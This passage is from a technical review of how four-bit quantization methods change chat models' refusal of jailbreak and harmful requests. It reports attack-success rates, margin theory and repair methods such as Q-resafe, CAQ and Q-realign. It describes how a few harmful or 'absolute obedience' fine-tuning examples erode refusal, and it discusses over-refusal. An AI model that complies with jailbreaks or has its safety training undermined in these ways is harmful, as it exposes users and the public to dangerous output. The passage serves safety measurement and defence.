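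Both shifts depend on how the reply begins. When Kaya supplied a short generic opening on the jailbreak prompts, Llama's shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points). Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift was already present with two supplied tokens (+6.8 points). With no supplied tokens, just a plain harmful request, the original model complied with 9 requests (1.6%) and the four-bit build with 24 (4.3%). That rise is statistically significant but small, and it is the figure closest to what the direct-request audits measure.

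### Fewer jailbreaks answered, but not a safer model

The four-bit Llama seems to comply with fewer jailbreaks because it refuses more prompts written in that style, harmful or not, rather than because it recognises harm better. Kaya tested it on harmless prompts, including 210 from WildJailbreak that make innocent requests in the style of a jailbreak. It refused 15.2% of these, compared with 9.5% for the original model. On XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts, its over-refusal rate hardly changed (−0.4 points).

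In the Qwen models, refusals fell instead. Qwen3-4B's refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts dropped from 21.0% to 12.4%, and Qwen2.5-3B's over-refusal on XSTest dropped by 6.4 points. Kaya did not plan the tests on harmless jailbreak-style prompts in advance, and the XSTest drop is not significant after correction. Still, Abbas and colleagues also found mixed effects with NF4, with over-refusal rising significantly in two models and falling significantly in two. Four-bit rounding apparently does not consistently make chat models more or less cautious.

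### The same tests with AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M

Kaya then built the two models that had shifted with other methods and repeated the test in which each had shifted. mlx-lm calibrated AWQ and GPTQ on 128 passages of 512 tokens and wrote both in the same format as its default. Shifts are in points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
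|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 (1.4 to 8.2) | +1.0 (−3.0 to 4.8) |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 (−9.2 to −1.2) |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 (−4.4 to 2.1) | +2.5 (−0.8 to 6.0) |

The Llama column is the clearest evidence so far that the method can change refusal at equal bit width. Round-to-nearest and AWQ used the same original model, storage format, runtime and prompts, yet their shifts are 11 points apart and their intervals don't overlap. AWQ and GPTQ are 6.2 points apart. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough margin of 5.6 points, so that gap is only just larger than chance would explain. GPTQ complied less than AWQ here, whereas AWQ had a slight lead in the audits.

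AWQ's result for Llama doesn't make it the safe choice, because it shifted Qwen2.5-3B nearly as much as plain rounding did.

GPTQ failed on Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya measured how much probability each build gives to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. This GPTQ build lost 9.3 nats per token, which makes a typical token of those replies about 11,000 times less probable. A version with some layers at six bits, averaging 4.70 bits per weight, was just as bad, so the fault lies in how the GPTQ procedure ran on this model. Kaya was right to exclude the build, because a refusal rate is meaningless for a model that can't write ordinary text.

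Q4_K_M ran in llama.cpp, so the runtime could also have affected its results. Kaya sent both programs the same prompts as token IDs, which rules out a difference in chat templates. The 16-bit originals differed between the two programs by only 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.8 for Llama, and neither difference was significant. This fits the suspicion that the large runtime gap in Kadadekar's data came mainly from prompt formatting.

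Q4_K_M still changed many individual labels, 15.8% in Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% in Llama, but the changes nearly cancelled out. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) found the same pattern on a far larger scale with Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that makes decisions instead of chatting. Over 31,275 questions, Clef's Q4_K_M build got 436 wrong that the original had got right, but the total number of correct answers fell by only six.

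How large a shift could Q4_K_M have hidden? Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative formula for the smallest shift that a paired test will usually find. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is

2.8 · √(churn / number of prompts).

For Q4_K_M this comes to 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 4.8 on Llama. The test could therefore easily have missed a real shift of three or four points, and the interval for Llama includes rises in compliance of up to six points.

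The table also has a selection effect. Kaya ran the other methods only in the two tests where round-to-nearest had shifted a model, so round-to-nearest was bound to look bad in both. Q4_K_M might shift Qwen3-4B, or Llama in the forced start, but Kaya didn't test those cases. To call Q4_K_M safer than round-to-nearest, a researcher would have to run both on every model and every test. The comparison also has no bitsandbytes build, and Kaya made his GGUF files without an importance matrix, so it doesn't show how NF4 or many of the k-quants that people download would compare.

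### More bits did not remove the shift

Q4_K_M has half a bit per weight more than the default build, which could explain why it did better. Kaya tested this by making other builds of Qwen2.5-3B with mlx-lm. The table lists them with their loss of likelihood, which is the average drop in the log probability of the original's harmless replies:

| Build of Qwen2.5-3B | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss (nats per token) | Forced-start shift (points) |
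|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Mixed four and six bits | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

Plain rounding with groups of 32 uses as many bits as Q4_K_M and still shifted the model by 4.1 points, so the bit budget alone doesn't explain Q4_K_M's result. The evidence that the two methods differ is modest, though. Their results are 5.3 points apart, and the margin of error on that gap is nearly five points if the interval for plain rounding is about as wide as its neighbours'. The shift was about two points smaller when the group size was halved, but a change that small could be chance.

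mlx-lm's mixed recipe gives six bits to the same attention value and feed-forward matrices as Q4_K_M, yet the mixed build had the largest shift in the table. The extra bits in those matrices clearly didn't protect Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M also stores the word embedding table at six bits, which the mixed build doesn't. Q4_K_M's result could still be due to that difference, the way Q4_K chooses its values, or luck.

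MXFP4 is a floating-point format in which 32 weights share one 8-bit scale. It reduced likelihood the most in all three models, but it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance unchanged and lowered Llama's free-start compliance by 16.0 points, the largest drop of any format on that model. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen also failed to stop and generated a user message of its own, which none of the other builds did.

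Neither bits per weight nor lost likelihood ranks these shifts by size. Llama lost less likelihood under default rounding (0.038 nats) than either Qwen model but had the largest free-start shift. Kaya didn't run a task benchmark, so some other measure of ability might rank them better.

### Reversed, shuffled and random errors

A four-bit build's changes to the weights have both a size and a pattern. If refusal were simply fragile, any change of that size might shift a given model's refusals in the same direction, and the choice of method would hardly matter. To test this, Kaya took the default build's rounding error E (the quantized weights minus the original ones) and added altered versions of it to the 16-bit weights. The reversed, shuffled and Gaussian versions change every row of every matrix by the same total amount as the real build.

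| Version of the error | What it preserves | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, stored at 16 bits | everything | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | pattern and size, with the opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three draws) | the set of errors in each group of 64 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three draws) | the size of each row's error | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
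| Real, halved | pattern and sign | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real, doubled | pattern and sign | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The 16-bit copy of the real error reproduced both shifts, so the weight values cause them, not the way mlx-lm computes with packed four-bit numbers.

Reversing the rounding error shifted each model in the opposite direction. Neither reversed build differs significantly from the original, but each differs clearly from the real build. If every disturbance shifted a model the same way, the reversed error would have done so too. Half the gap between the real and reversed builds estimates the part of the shift that changes sign with the error, which is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B (interval 2.8 to 6.4) and −7.0 for Llama (−9.1 to −4.9). In Llama, another −3.3 points did not change sign, so up to a third of its shift may be a general response to disturbance.

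The shuffled builds keep every group's errors but attach them to the wrong weights, and the Gaussian builds keep only the size of the error. Together, the six builds average a shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. The size of the error therefore doesn't determine the direction of the shift.

The effect varies with the size of the rounding error, so it isn't an all-or-nothing accident. As the error was scaled from reversed through half and full to double size, compliance rose steadily in Qwen2.5-3B, by about 4.6 points per unit of error, and fell steadily in Llama, by about 7.2 points per unit. The doubled builds are badly damaged, but the pattern holds without them.

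Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. That is right in the sense that a different error of the same size need not produce them. But six random draws can't support the stronger claim that rounding error shifts refusal more than random error does. One shuffled build shifted Llama's refusal rate by −7.3 points and one Gaussian build shifted it by +6.5, both with intervals that exclude zero. The standard deviation across the six Llama draws is 5.0 points, so the real shift is about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with about 2.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya's interval for the difference between real and random errors (−12.3 to −5.9 for Llama) resamples the prompts but treats the six draws as fixed, so it leaves out the variation among them.

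The shuffled Llama builds shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian ones shifted by +2.5. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's average error, which may explain the difference, but with three draws of each kind it could be chance.

A rounding method's effect on refusal may therefore be much like a random draw. Part of the spread among the Llama draws is measurement noise. Without it, two random errors of this size would typically differ by about five points, and the one that did better on this model could easily do worse on the next. Refusal barely changes in some models. In Qwen3-4B's forced-start test, the reversed error, two shuffles and a Gaussian draw all stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

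### Why equal errors can push in opposite directions

A first-order approximation explains most of this pattern. For one prompt, let the refusal margin m be the log probability of a refusing first token minus that of a complying one. The model refuses under greedy decoding when m is positive. Let G be the gradient of m, the list of how much m changes per unit change in each weight. For a small rounding error E,

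m(W + E) ≈ m(W) + ⟨G, E⟩, where ⟨G, E⟩ = Σ GᵢEᵢ.

The sum ⟨G, E⟩ is the inner product of the gradient and the error, so it depends on how well the errors line up with the gradient as well as on how large they are.

Suppose the original gives the refusing token a probability of 0.48 and the complying one 0.46. The margin is ln(0.48/0.46) = 0.043. Two methods round the same four weights:

| Weight | Gradient | Error, method A | Effect on margin | Error, method B | Effect on margin |
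|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Total | | | −0.12 | | +0.10 |

Both sets of errors have a summed square of 0.0010, so they are equal in size by that measure. Method A lowers the margin to −0.077 and the model complies, while Method B raises it to 0.143 and the model refuses more firmly than before. Reversing the signs of A's errors would raise the margin to 0.163.

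The formula also predicts the results of the other controls. Doubling E doubles the change in the margin. If E is random with independent entries, ⟨G, E⟩ has mean zero and standard deviation ‖G‖·‖E‖/√N for N weights, so a single draw can move the margin in either direction, but the changes cancel over many draws. The part of Llama's shift that kept its sign when the error was reversed would have to come from the terms that the approximation leaves out. The largest of these depends on the square of E, so reversing E doesn't change its sign.

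A shift in the refusal rate also requires that the gradients of the borderline prompts share a component and that E aligns with it. If the gradients had nothing in common, any error would raise some margins and lower others, causing churn but no shift. The Q4_K_M errors evidently moved many margins without aligning with a shared component.

The same reasoning suggests why likelihood is a poor warning of changes in refusal. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) expands a model's loss in the same way. But training drives the loss towards a minimum, where its gradient is close to zero, so the increase in loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Nothing drives the gradient of a refusal margin to zero, so the refusal shift grows roughly in proportion to the error. Halving the error should cut the increase in loss to about a quarter, but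 the refusal shift only to about a half. In Kaya's half-size builds, the increase in loss fell to 23% of its full value for Qwen2.5-3B and 13% for Llama, while the refusal shifts fell to 44% and 56%. The half-size Llama build was 5.8 points less compliant, although its loss had risen by only 0.005 nats per token, which a perplexity check would probably miss.

Even for the loss, the gradient may not be negligible. In *First-Order Error Matters*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues point out that methods which compensate for rounding error, as GPTQ does, often treat the gradient as negligible, and they dispute that assumption.

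### Small margins flip first

If rounding changes margins by limited amounts, it should mostly flip decisions that had small margins in the original model. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) tested this on first-token refusal margins. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that were lost were those with the smallest margins in the original model. The paper also compared real four-bit rounding error with random weight noise that favours no direction, and the noise model predicted too few flips. Real rounding error therefore seems to disturb refusal decisions more than random noise does. This can be consistent with Kaya's random controls, since extra flips toward and away from refusal can cancel out in the refusal rate.

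Other kinds of decision also flip mostly when the original margin is small. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score replies, under NF4 and other quantizers. It computes z = |m|/σ for each decision, where m is the original margin and σ is the typical size of the change that quantization causes in that model. Gaussian noise would flip a decision with probability Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% at z = 0 and 2.3% at z = 2. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the flips had z below 2. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones across 50 quantized models.

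*QuantiBias* argues that safety training gives refusals of openly harmful requests a wide margin, so they survive four-bit rounding. Kaya's results fit this, since compliance with plain requests changed by less than three points in all three models. The larger shifts came with jailbreaks and supplied openings, which bring more replies close to the boundary. But *QuantiBias* treats bit width as setting the size of the disturbance, and size can't explain why AWQ and plain rounding had different effects on Llama.

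Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, describe the change differently. As Kaya reports, they studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, to different degrees for different kinds of decision. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, give their rule as

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

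with c usually below one. Shrinkage by itself can't flip a greedy decision, because multiplying a margin by a positive c leaves its sign alone. It only brings decisions closer to the boundary, where noise can tip them. A consistent shift in refusal would have to come mainly from the offset b, and Kaya's results imply that b is negative for Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start and positive for Llama in the free start.

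Khan and Tiwari fitted this rule to a different kind of model, a 421-million-parameter encoder that picks one of several listed options. At four bits with groups of 32, they found c = 1.01, so the margins hardly shrank. Instead, the original model's preferred option lost a constant 0.43 on average, with a random spread of 1.30. It is therefore uncertain whether margins shrink in general, and an encoder may be a poor guide to chat models.

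On ordinary text, the choice of method seems to matter less. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of three- and four-bit methods on web text and found that the two methods' errors correlated at 0.82 on average. A passage that is hard for one quantized model is usually hard for another. But these errors measure only how badly each model does on a passage, and two methods can do equally badly while pushing a borderline refusal in opposite directions.

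### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya also looked for the shift inside the models. For each prompt, he measured how far the activations lie along the original model's refusal direction just before the first token is generated, and how much each build changed that value. The value should fall in a build that complies more.

In Qwen2.5-3B's forced start, the default build lowered the position by 0.80, while the reversed error raised it by 0.13. Half the error lowered it by 0.36, and double the error lowered it by 2.16. In Llama's free start, the real error raised the position and the reversed error lowered it, each by 0.13. Both models moved in the direction their behaviour suggests.

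However, the position also moved in builds whose behaviour didn't change. One Gaussian build of Qwen2.5-3B lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, without making the model more compliant. The default build lowered it by 1.42 in the free start, almost twice as much as in the forced start, but compliance in the free start didn't rise. The Llama build with doubled error, which reduced compliance more than any other build, moved the position in the wrong direction. Across all builds, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 for Llama (barely significant). Measuring this position therefore can't replace counting the replies.

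## Calibration data and methods designed to keep refusal

Neither GPTQ nor AWQ includes refusal in its objective, so the good result that Kaya found with AWQ on Llama-3.2-3B was not a design goal. Other researchers have tried to preserve refusal by changing the calibration data or the quantity that the method minimizes. If this works without extra bits, the choice of algorithm can affect refusal, even though neither AWQ nor GPTQ consistently preserves it better than the other.

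Papers on this subject often use "calibration data" to mean either text used to decide how to round a finished model's weights or text used to train a model. GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's importance matrix use the first kind. If that text contains a harmful reply, these methods are designed to preserve the model's computations on it, and they don't make the reply more likely. QLoRA and other training methods make the replies in their data more likely, so a few harmful examples can teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Only the first kind of data is relevant to the comparison of GPTQ, AWQ and k-quants.

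### What Q-resafe measured

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at four and eight bits with AWQ and three methods that involve training. AQLM stores groups of weights as sums of entries from learned lists and then fine-tunes the result, LLM-QAT trains all the weights while simulating the rounding, and QLoRA trains adapters.

For the training methods, they used three kinds of data: harmless conversations from UltraChat, ten examples that teach absolute obedience without openly harmful content, and harmful requests from AdvBench with harmful replies. They also trained the 16-bit model on the obedience and harmful examples, which shows how much damage training does by itself. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench for the 16-bit and four-bit versions of Llama, in per cent:

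| Version | Harmless data | Obedience examples | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, trained on the same data | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 93.8 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| Q-resafe repair | 1.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 |

Before training, the original Llama complied with 0.3% of the requests. Training it on a hundred harmful examples raised that to 80.3% without any quantization, so training accounts for most of the damage in that column. Training accounts for nearly all of the damage in Gemma, where the 16-bit model complied with 70.0% of the requests and the quantized ones with 66.0% to 75.9%. With only ten harmful examples, the quantized versions of both models did clearly worse than the 16-bit ones, so quantization or the way these methods train may make a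 model easier to corrupt.

The harmless-data column looks the most relevant to ordinary users, but it has no 16-bit control. In that column, going from eight bits to four raised Llama's attack success rate by only 0.6 to 1.8 points, although the steps of a four-bit grid are 17 times as large. With QLoRA, the rate rose from 0.3% to 41.7% at eight bits and 42.3% at four. If rounding error had caused the rise, the eight-bit rate should have been much lower.

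The 0.3% may also come from an easier test. Chen and colleagues report that when they tested models before fine-tuning, they used system prompts designed to produce safe replies. For the builds trained on harmless or harmful data, they used a system prompt instructing the model to always execute the user's instructions.

### AWQ and NF4 in the same paper

Chen and colleagues list AWQ as a method that needs no data, though it does use sample text, and they didn't vary that text. They tested it by changing the sampling settings to provoke harmful replies. Their summary gives an attack success rate of 42.4% for the four-bit Llama, but under the same setting the original already scored 25.1%. The table averages the six settings they report:

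| Model | 16-bit | AWQ, eight bits | AWQ, four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 9.7 | 15.8 | 15.9 |

Again, the eight-bit builds did almost as badly as the four-bit ones. I suspect the AWQ builds differed from the originals in something besides rounding, such as the software or the prompt.

The paper also has one of the few NF4 measurements published alongside AWQ. In a table of bitsandbytes formats, the attack success rate was 23.9% with NF4, 35.2% with FP4 (another four-bit format) and 19.2% with the eight-bit LLM.int8(). The paper doesn't give the model or sampling settings for this table. Four-bit AWQ had an attack success rate of 17.4% in one of the paper's other tests and 30% to 42% under the sampling attacks on Llama, so NF4's rate could be higher or lower than AWQ's.

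### What the repair step restores

Q-resafe repairs a quantized model by further training. For each prompt x, Chen and colleagues collect a reply from the 16-bit model, y⁺, and one from the quantized model, y⁻. They treat y⁺ as the better reply and minimize the DPO loss

−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π is the model under repair, π₀ is the quantized model before repair, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely, relative to where they started.

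Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each weight by |weight × gradient| on calibration prompts, selects the top 60%, and repeats the selection every 1,000 steps. It then rounds the update to the same low-bit format as the rest of the model.

With harmless data, the repaired four-bit Llama had an attack success rate of 1.8% and the repaired Gemma 10.1%, close to the original models' 0.3% and 9.2%. With the obedience or harmful data, the repaired Llama's rate was about 14%, much lower than the unrepaired builds' but well above the original's.

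Most of this gain comes from the training. When Chen and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to a QLoRA build, the attack success rate was 2.4%, the same as with Q-resafe. For LLM-QAT, the two rates were 1.5% and 1.6%. Selecting weights mainly saved time. Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours, while DPO on the QLoRA build took 3.8. The repaired file was 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for QLoRA.

The AWQ repair involves no training. It keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to four, an approach that Al Hakim and colleagues adapted for their own protected builds. The repair lowered Llama's average attack success rate from 36.4% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 24.6%. However, Al Hakim and colleagues' builds were far larger than four-bit ones, and the repaired AWQ model probably is too, so this result doesn't show that a better four-bit rounding exists.

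Chen and colleagues didn't test over-refusal. The repaired models did well on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two tests of general helpfulness, so they don't refuse everything. They could still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous more often, and these tests rarely include such requests.

### A loss that uses the base model as a warning

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, by Wee and colleagues, changes the objective without training the weights. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), inserts an invertible matrix T into each layer:

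WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

Without rounding, T cancels out. With rounding, it determines where the errors fall, so CAQ can choose between different patterns of error by adjusting T. The procedure uses 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

1. Run each sample through the chat model and through the pretrained base model from which it was made, and record both sets of next-token probabilities.
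2. Select the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and separately the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the two models.
3. Adjust T to minimize

L = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α·KL(base ‖ quantized), with α = 0.75.

4. Round the transformed weights with GPTQ.

CAQ computes the first KL divergence on the chat model's most likely tokens, which pulls the quantized model towards the chat model. It computes the second on the tokens that differ most, which pushes the quantized model away from the base model.

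The most useful experiment changes only the loss. All four quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct below have four-bit weights and activations and use the same kind of transformation:

| Objective | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit chat model) | 7.23 | 68.25 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21 | 57.2 |
| KL to the chat model, all tokens | 8.28 | 62.33 | 58.0 |
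| KL to the chat model, top tokens | 8.29 | 62.78 | 57.5 |
| CAQ | 8.41 | 62.73 | 60.1 |

CAQ scored 2.1 points higher on SafetyBench than the best alternative, with about the same general knowledge. But lowering α from 0.75 to 0.5 reduced CAQ's score from 60.1 to 58.1, hardly better than plain KL. Wee and colleagues compared values of α on this same model and benchmark, so the 60.1 is partly the result of picking the best one. CAQ's lead over OSTQuant, the method it builds on, was only 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B.

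CAQ's lead over standard GPTQ and round-to-nearest is much larger, but those baselines had stopped working as language models. With both weights and activations at four bits, their perplexities on Llama-3.1-8B were 60.8 and 118.4. Their SafetyBench scores of about 37% can't be applied to ordinary GPTQ builds, which quantize only the weights.

SafetyBench is also a poor guide to refusal, because removing Llama's refusal direction didn't affect the model's score. The only result that measures refusal more directly is a chart of attack success on AdvBench for Qwen2-7B, in which CAQ did best. It is also unclear why Wikipedia text would help with refusal, since the tokens in it on which a chat model and its base model differ probably have more to do with style than with harmful requests.

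### The loss can reward too much refusal

The subtracted term in the full-vocabulary version of Wee and colleagues' loss can grow without limit, so they are wrong to argue that this loss is lowest when the quantized model exactly matches the chat model.

Suppose that a reply can start with only two tokens, "I" for refusing and "Sure" for complying. The chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.60, and the base model gives it 0.20. With α = 0.75, the loss is:

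| Quantized model's probability of "I" | KL from chat | KL from base | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| 0.60 (same as chat) | 0 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.83 | −0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.91 | −0.87 |

The loss keeps falling even after the model becomes more likely to refuse than the chat model was. This flaw probably also explains why the full-vocabulary version broke down at α = 1, with perplexity above 69,000. Restricting the second term to the tokens that differ most prevented the breakdown, and perplexity was 8.43.

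In practice, T can only rearrange rounding errors, which limits how far CAQ can overshoot. But a method whose loss rewards extra refusal especially needs an over-refusal test, and the paper doesn't include one.

### Q-realign and deliberate distortion

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore refusal in chat models that have lost it through fine-tuning. In each layer of the original chat model, the method fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. It then quantizes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, using 50 harmless and 150 harmful samples, and adjusts the channel scaling and the thresholds for clipping large weights.

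The two kinds of sample have different objectives. For harmless ones, the method minimizes the squared change in the layer's output, much as GPTQ and AWQ do. For harmful ones, it minimizes

λ·log(1 + exp(−(v·h + b))),

where h is the quantized model's activation, v and b define the classifier's boundary, and λ sets the weight of this term. The loss is small when h lies well on the harmful side, where the original chat model would normally refuse.

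They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples:

| Version | Harmful replies (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| Q-realign, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7 | 47.8 |
| Q-realign, 4-bit weights only | 13.6 | 45.4 |
| Q-realign, 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9 | 28.4 |

In the four-bit weight-only test, the one relevant to this comparison, harmful replies fell by about 31 points and MMLU by about three. Tan and colleagues compared Q-realign with other defences against harmful fine-tuning, but not with a four-bit AWQ, GPTQ or round-to-nearest build of the same model. Ordinary rounding could therefore account for part of the drop in harmful replies, though probably not much of it.

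The objective matters, because at eight bits the share of harmful replies rose from 8.7% to 15.8% when harmful prompts made up half of the samples instead of three quarters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration text, since adding harmful samples also gives more weight to the safety objective.

I think Q-realign resembles light training more than better rounding. Eight-bit rounding alone changes the weights too little to cut harmful replies by 36 points, so the learned clipping must be shifting them in a useful direction. Q-realign is also meant to make a fine-tuned model safer, while an ordinary quantizer should leave refusal as it was.

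Tan and colleagues warn against judging such a method by harmful replies alone. When they used only harmful samples, the score became extremely low because the model's output was incoherent. They interpret the 2.9% in the table the same way, and the MMLU score of 28.4% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, they don't measure over-refusal in the working builds, and MMLU can't detect it because a model can pick the right option and still decline a harmless request.

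Abbas and colleagues found that with NF4, Llama-3.2-1B refused harmful requests almost as often as before, but its over-refusal rose by 5.2 points. In SmolLM2-360M, over-refusal fell by 7.2 points along with refusal of harmful requests, so it had become less inclined to refuse in general. A repair that reversed both changes would restore the original behaviour, but one aimed only at raising refusal of harmful requests might make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

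### Changing the objective at the same number of bits

The clearest four-bit evidence that changing the quantization objective can alter a model's behaviour concerns social bias. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a bias penalty to GPTQ and compares the result with standard GPTQ on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both versions were calibrated on examples from CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The penalty lowered the score on CrowS-Pairs itself from 62.4 to 56.8, where 50 means no preference for the stereotype. It also raised accuracy on UnQover, a bias test not used for calibration, from 32.0% to 43.5%.

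Weights can be rounded to four bits in an enormous number of ways, and a method whose objective includes a behaviour can find a rounding that changes that behaviour. *Fair-GPTQ* demonstrates this for bias, and Q-realign makes it likely for refusal. These results, along with Kaya's finding that errors of equal size can have opposite effects, are good reason to think that the algorithm can affect refusal at equal bit width. They are not a reason to expect consistent differences between standard AWQ, GPTQ and k-quants, since none of these methods chooses roundings to preserve refusal.

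### Tests of calibration text measure accuracy

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to measure refusal while varying only the calibration text of GPTQ or AWQ, or only the importance matrix of a GGUF build. Wee and colleagues leave the effect of calibration data on safety to future work. Other researchers have varied the calibration text but measured accuracy, perplexity or similar quantities.

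The effect is clearest at very low bit widths. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) compares two calibration sets, the Pile and FragCal, on Llama-3.1-70B at two bits. FragCal raised GPTQ's average accuracy on ten tasks by 2.3 points and lowered AWQ's by 0.1, though AWQ was run only once. This fits the earlier evidence that GPTQ depends more on its calibration text than AWQ does. But even with FragCal, the GPTQ build scored only 39%, compared with 72% for the original model, so it was badly damaged with either text. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) tries four calibration sets at three bits and also measures only perplexity and accuracy.

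Calibration text seems to matter less at about four bits. *Fair-GPTQ* found only minor differences in accuracy and perplexity when GPTQ was calibrated on web text or on either of two bias data sets. For GGUF files, Bartowski's *New imatrix dataset* reports tests on seven models, mostly Qwen. The choice of text for the importance matrix had little predictable effect above roughly four bits per weight, which includes Q4_K_M.

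Those results don't settle the question for refusal, which can shift when likelihood hardly changes. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* is more relevant because it also measures agreement with the original model's answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, AWQ versions of eight models agreed with their originals 85.2% of the time after calibration on WikiText and 87.9% with the best alternative. It is unknown whether the choice of calibration text would also affect how many prompts switch between refusal and compliance, or the overall refusal rate.

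### The missing experiment

GPTQ and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would be a sensible starting point. GPTQ uses the most information from its calibration text, and Kaya's GPTQ build of this model complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks than the original, so there is a shift to correct. The researcher would fix the group size, column order, damping and software, and compare two calibration texts:

- The ordinary text contains harmless requests in the model's chat format, with the original model's answers.
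- The refusal text has the same format, but replaces half of the conversations with harmful requests that the original refused, along with those refusals.

Both calibration sets should have the same number of passages and tokens, for instance 128 passages of 512 tokens. The ordinary set should not be web text, because any difference could then come from the chat format instead of the refusals. None of the calibration requests should appear in the test.

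Each kind of text would need several builds, because two random samples of the same kind also produce different rounding errors. Five samples of each would give ten builds. Those builds and the original model could each answer Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts and the 210 harmless requests written in the same style. That makes 6,710 replies, which is a small job for a 3B model.

With Kaya's random errors, Llama's shifts had a standard deviation of about five points. If GPTQ builds varied that much between samples, five builds per text would be enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about nine points in the average shift. Twenty per text would lower this threshold to between four and five points. Builds from similar texts probably vary less than random errors do, but a pilot with a few samples should check this before choosing the final number of builds.

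The better calibration text is the one whose builds stay closest to the original model on both sets of prompts. A higher refusal rate alone would be the wrong target, because the shift that needs correcting is a drop in compliance. If the refusal text raises compliance towards the original's rate without increasing over-refusal, the ordinary text lacked something needed to preserve refusal behaviour. If both texts give the same average shift and churn, calibration data probably isn't why GPTQ builds' refusals change.

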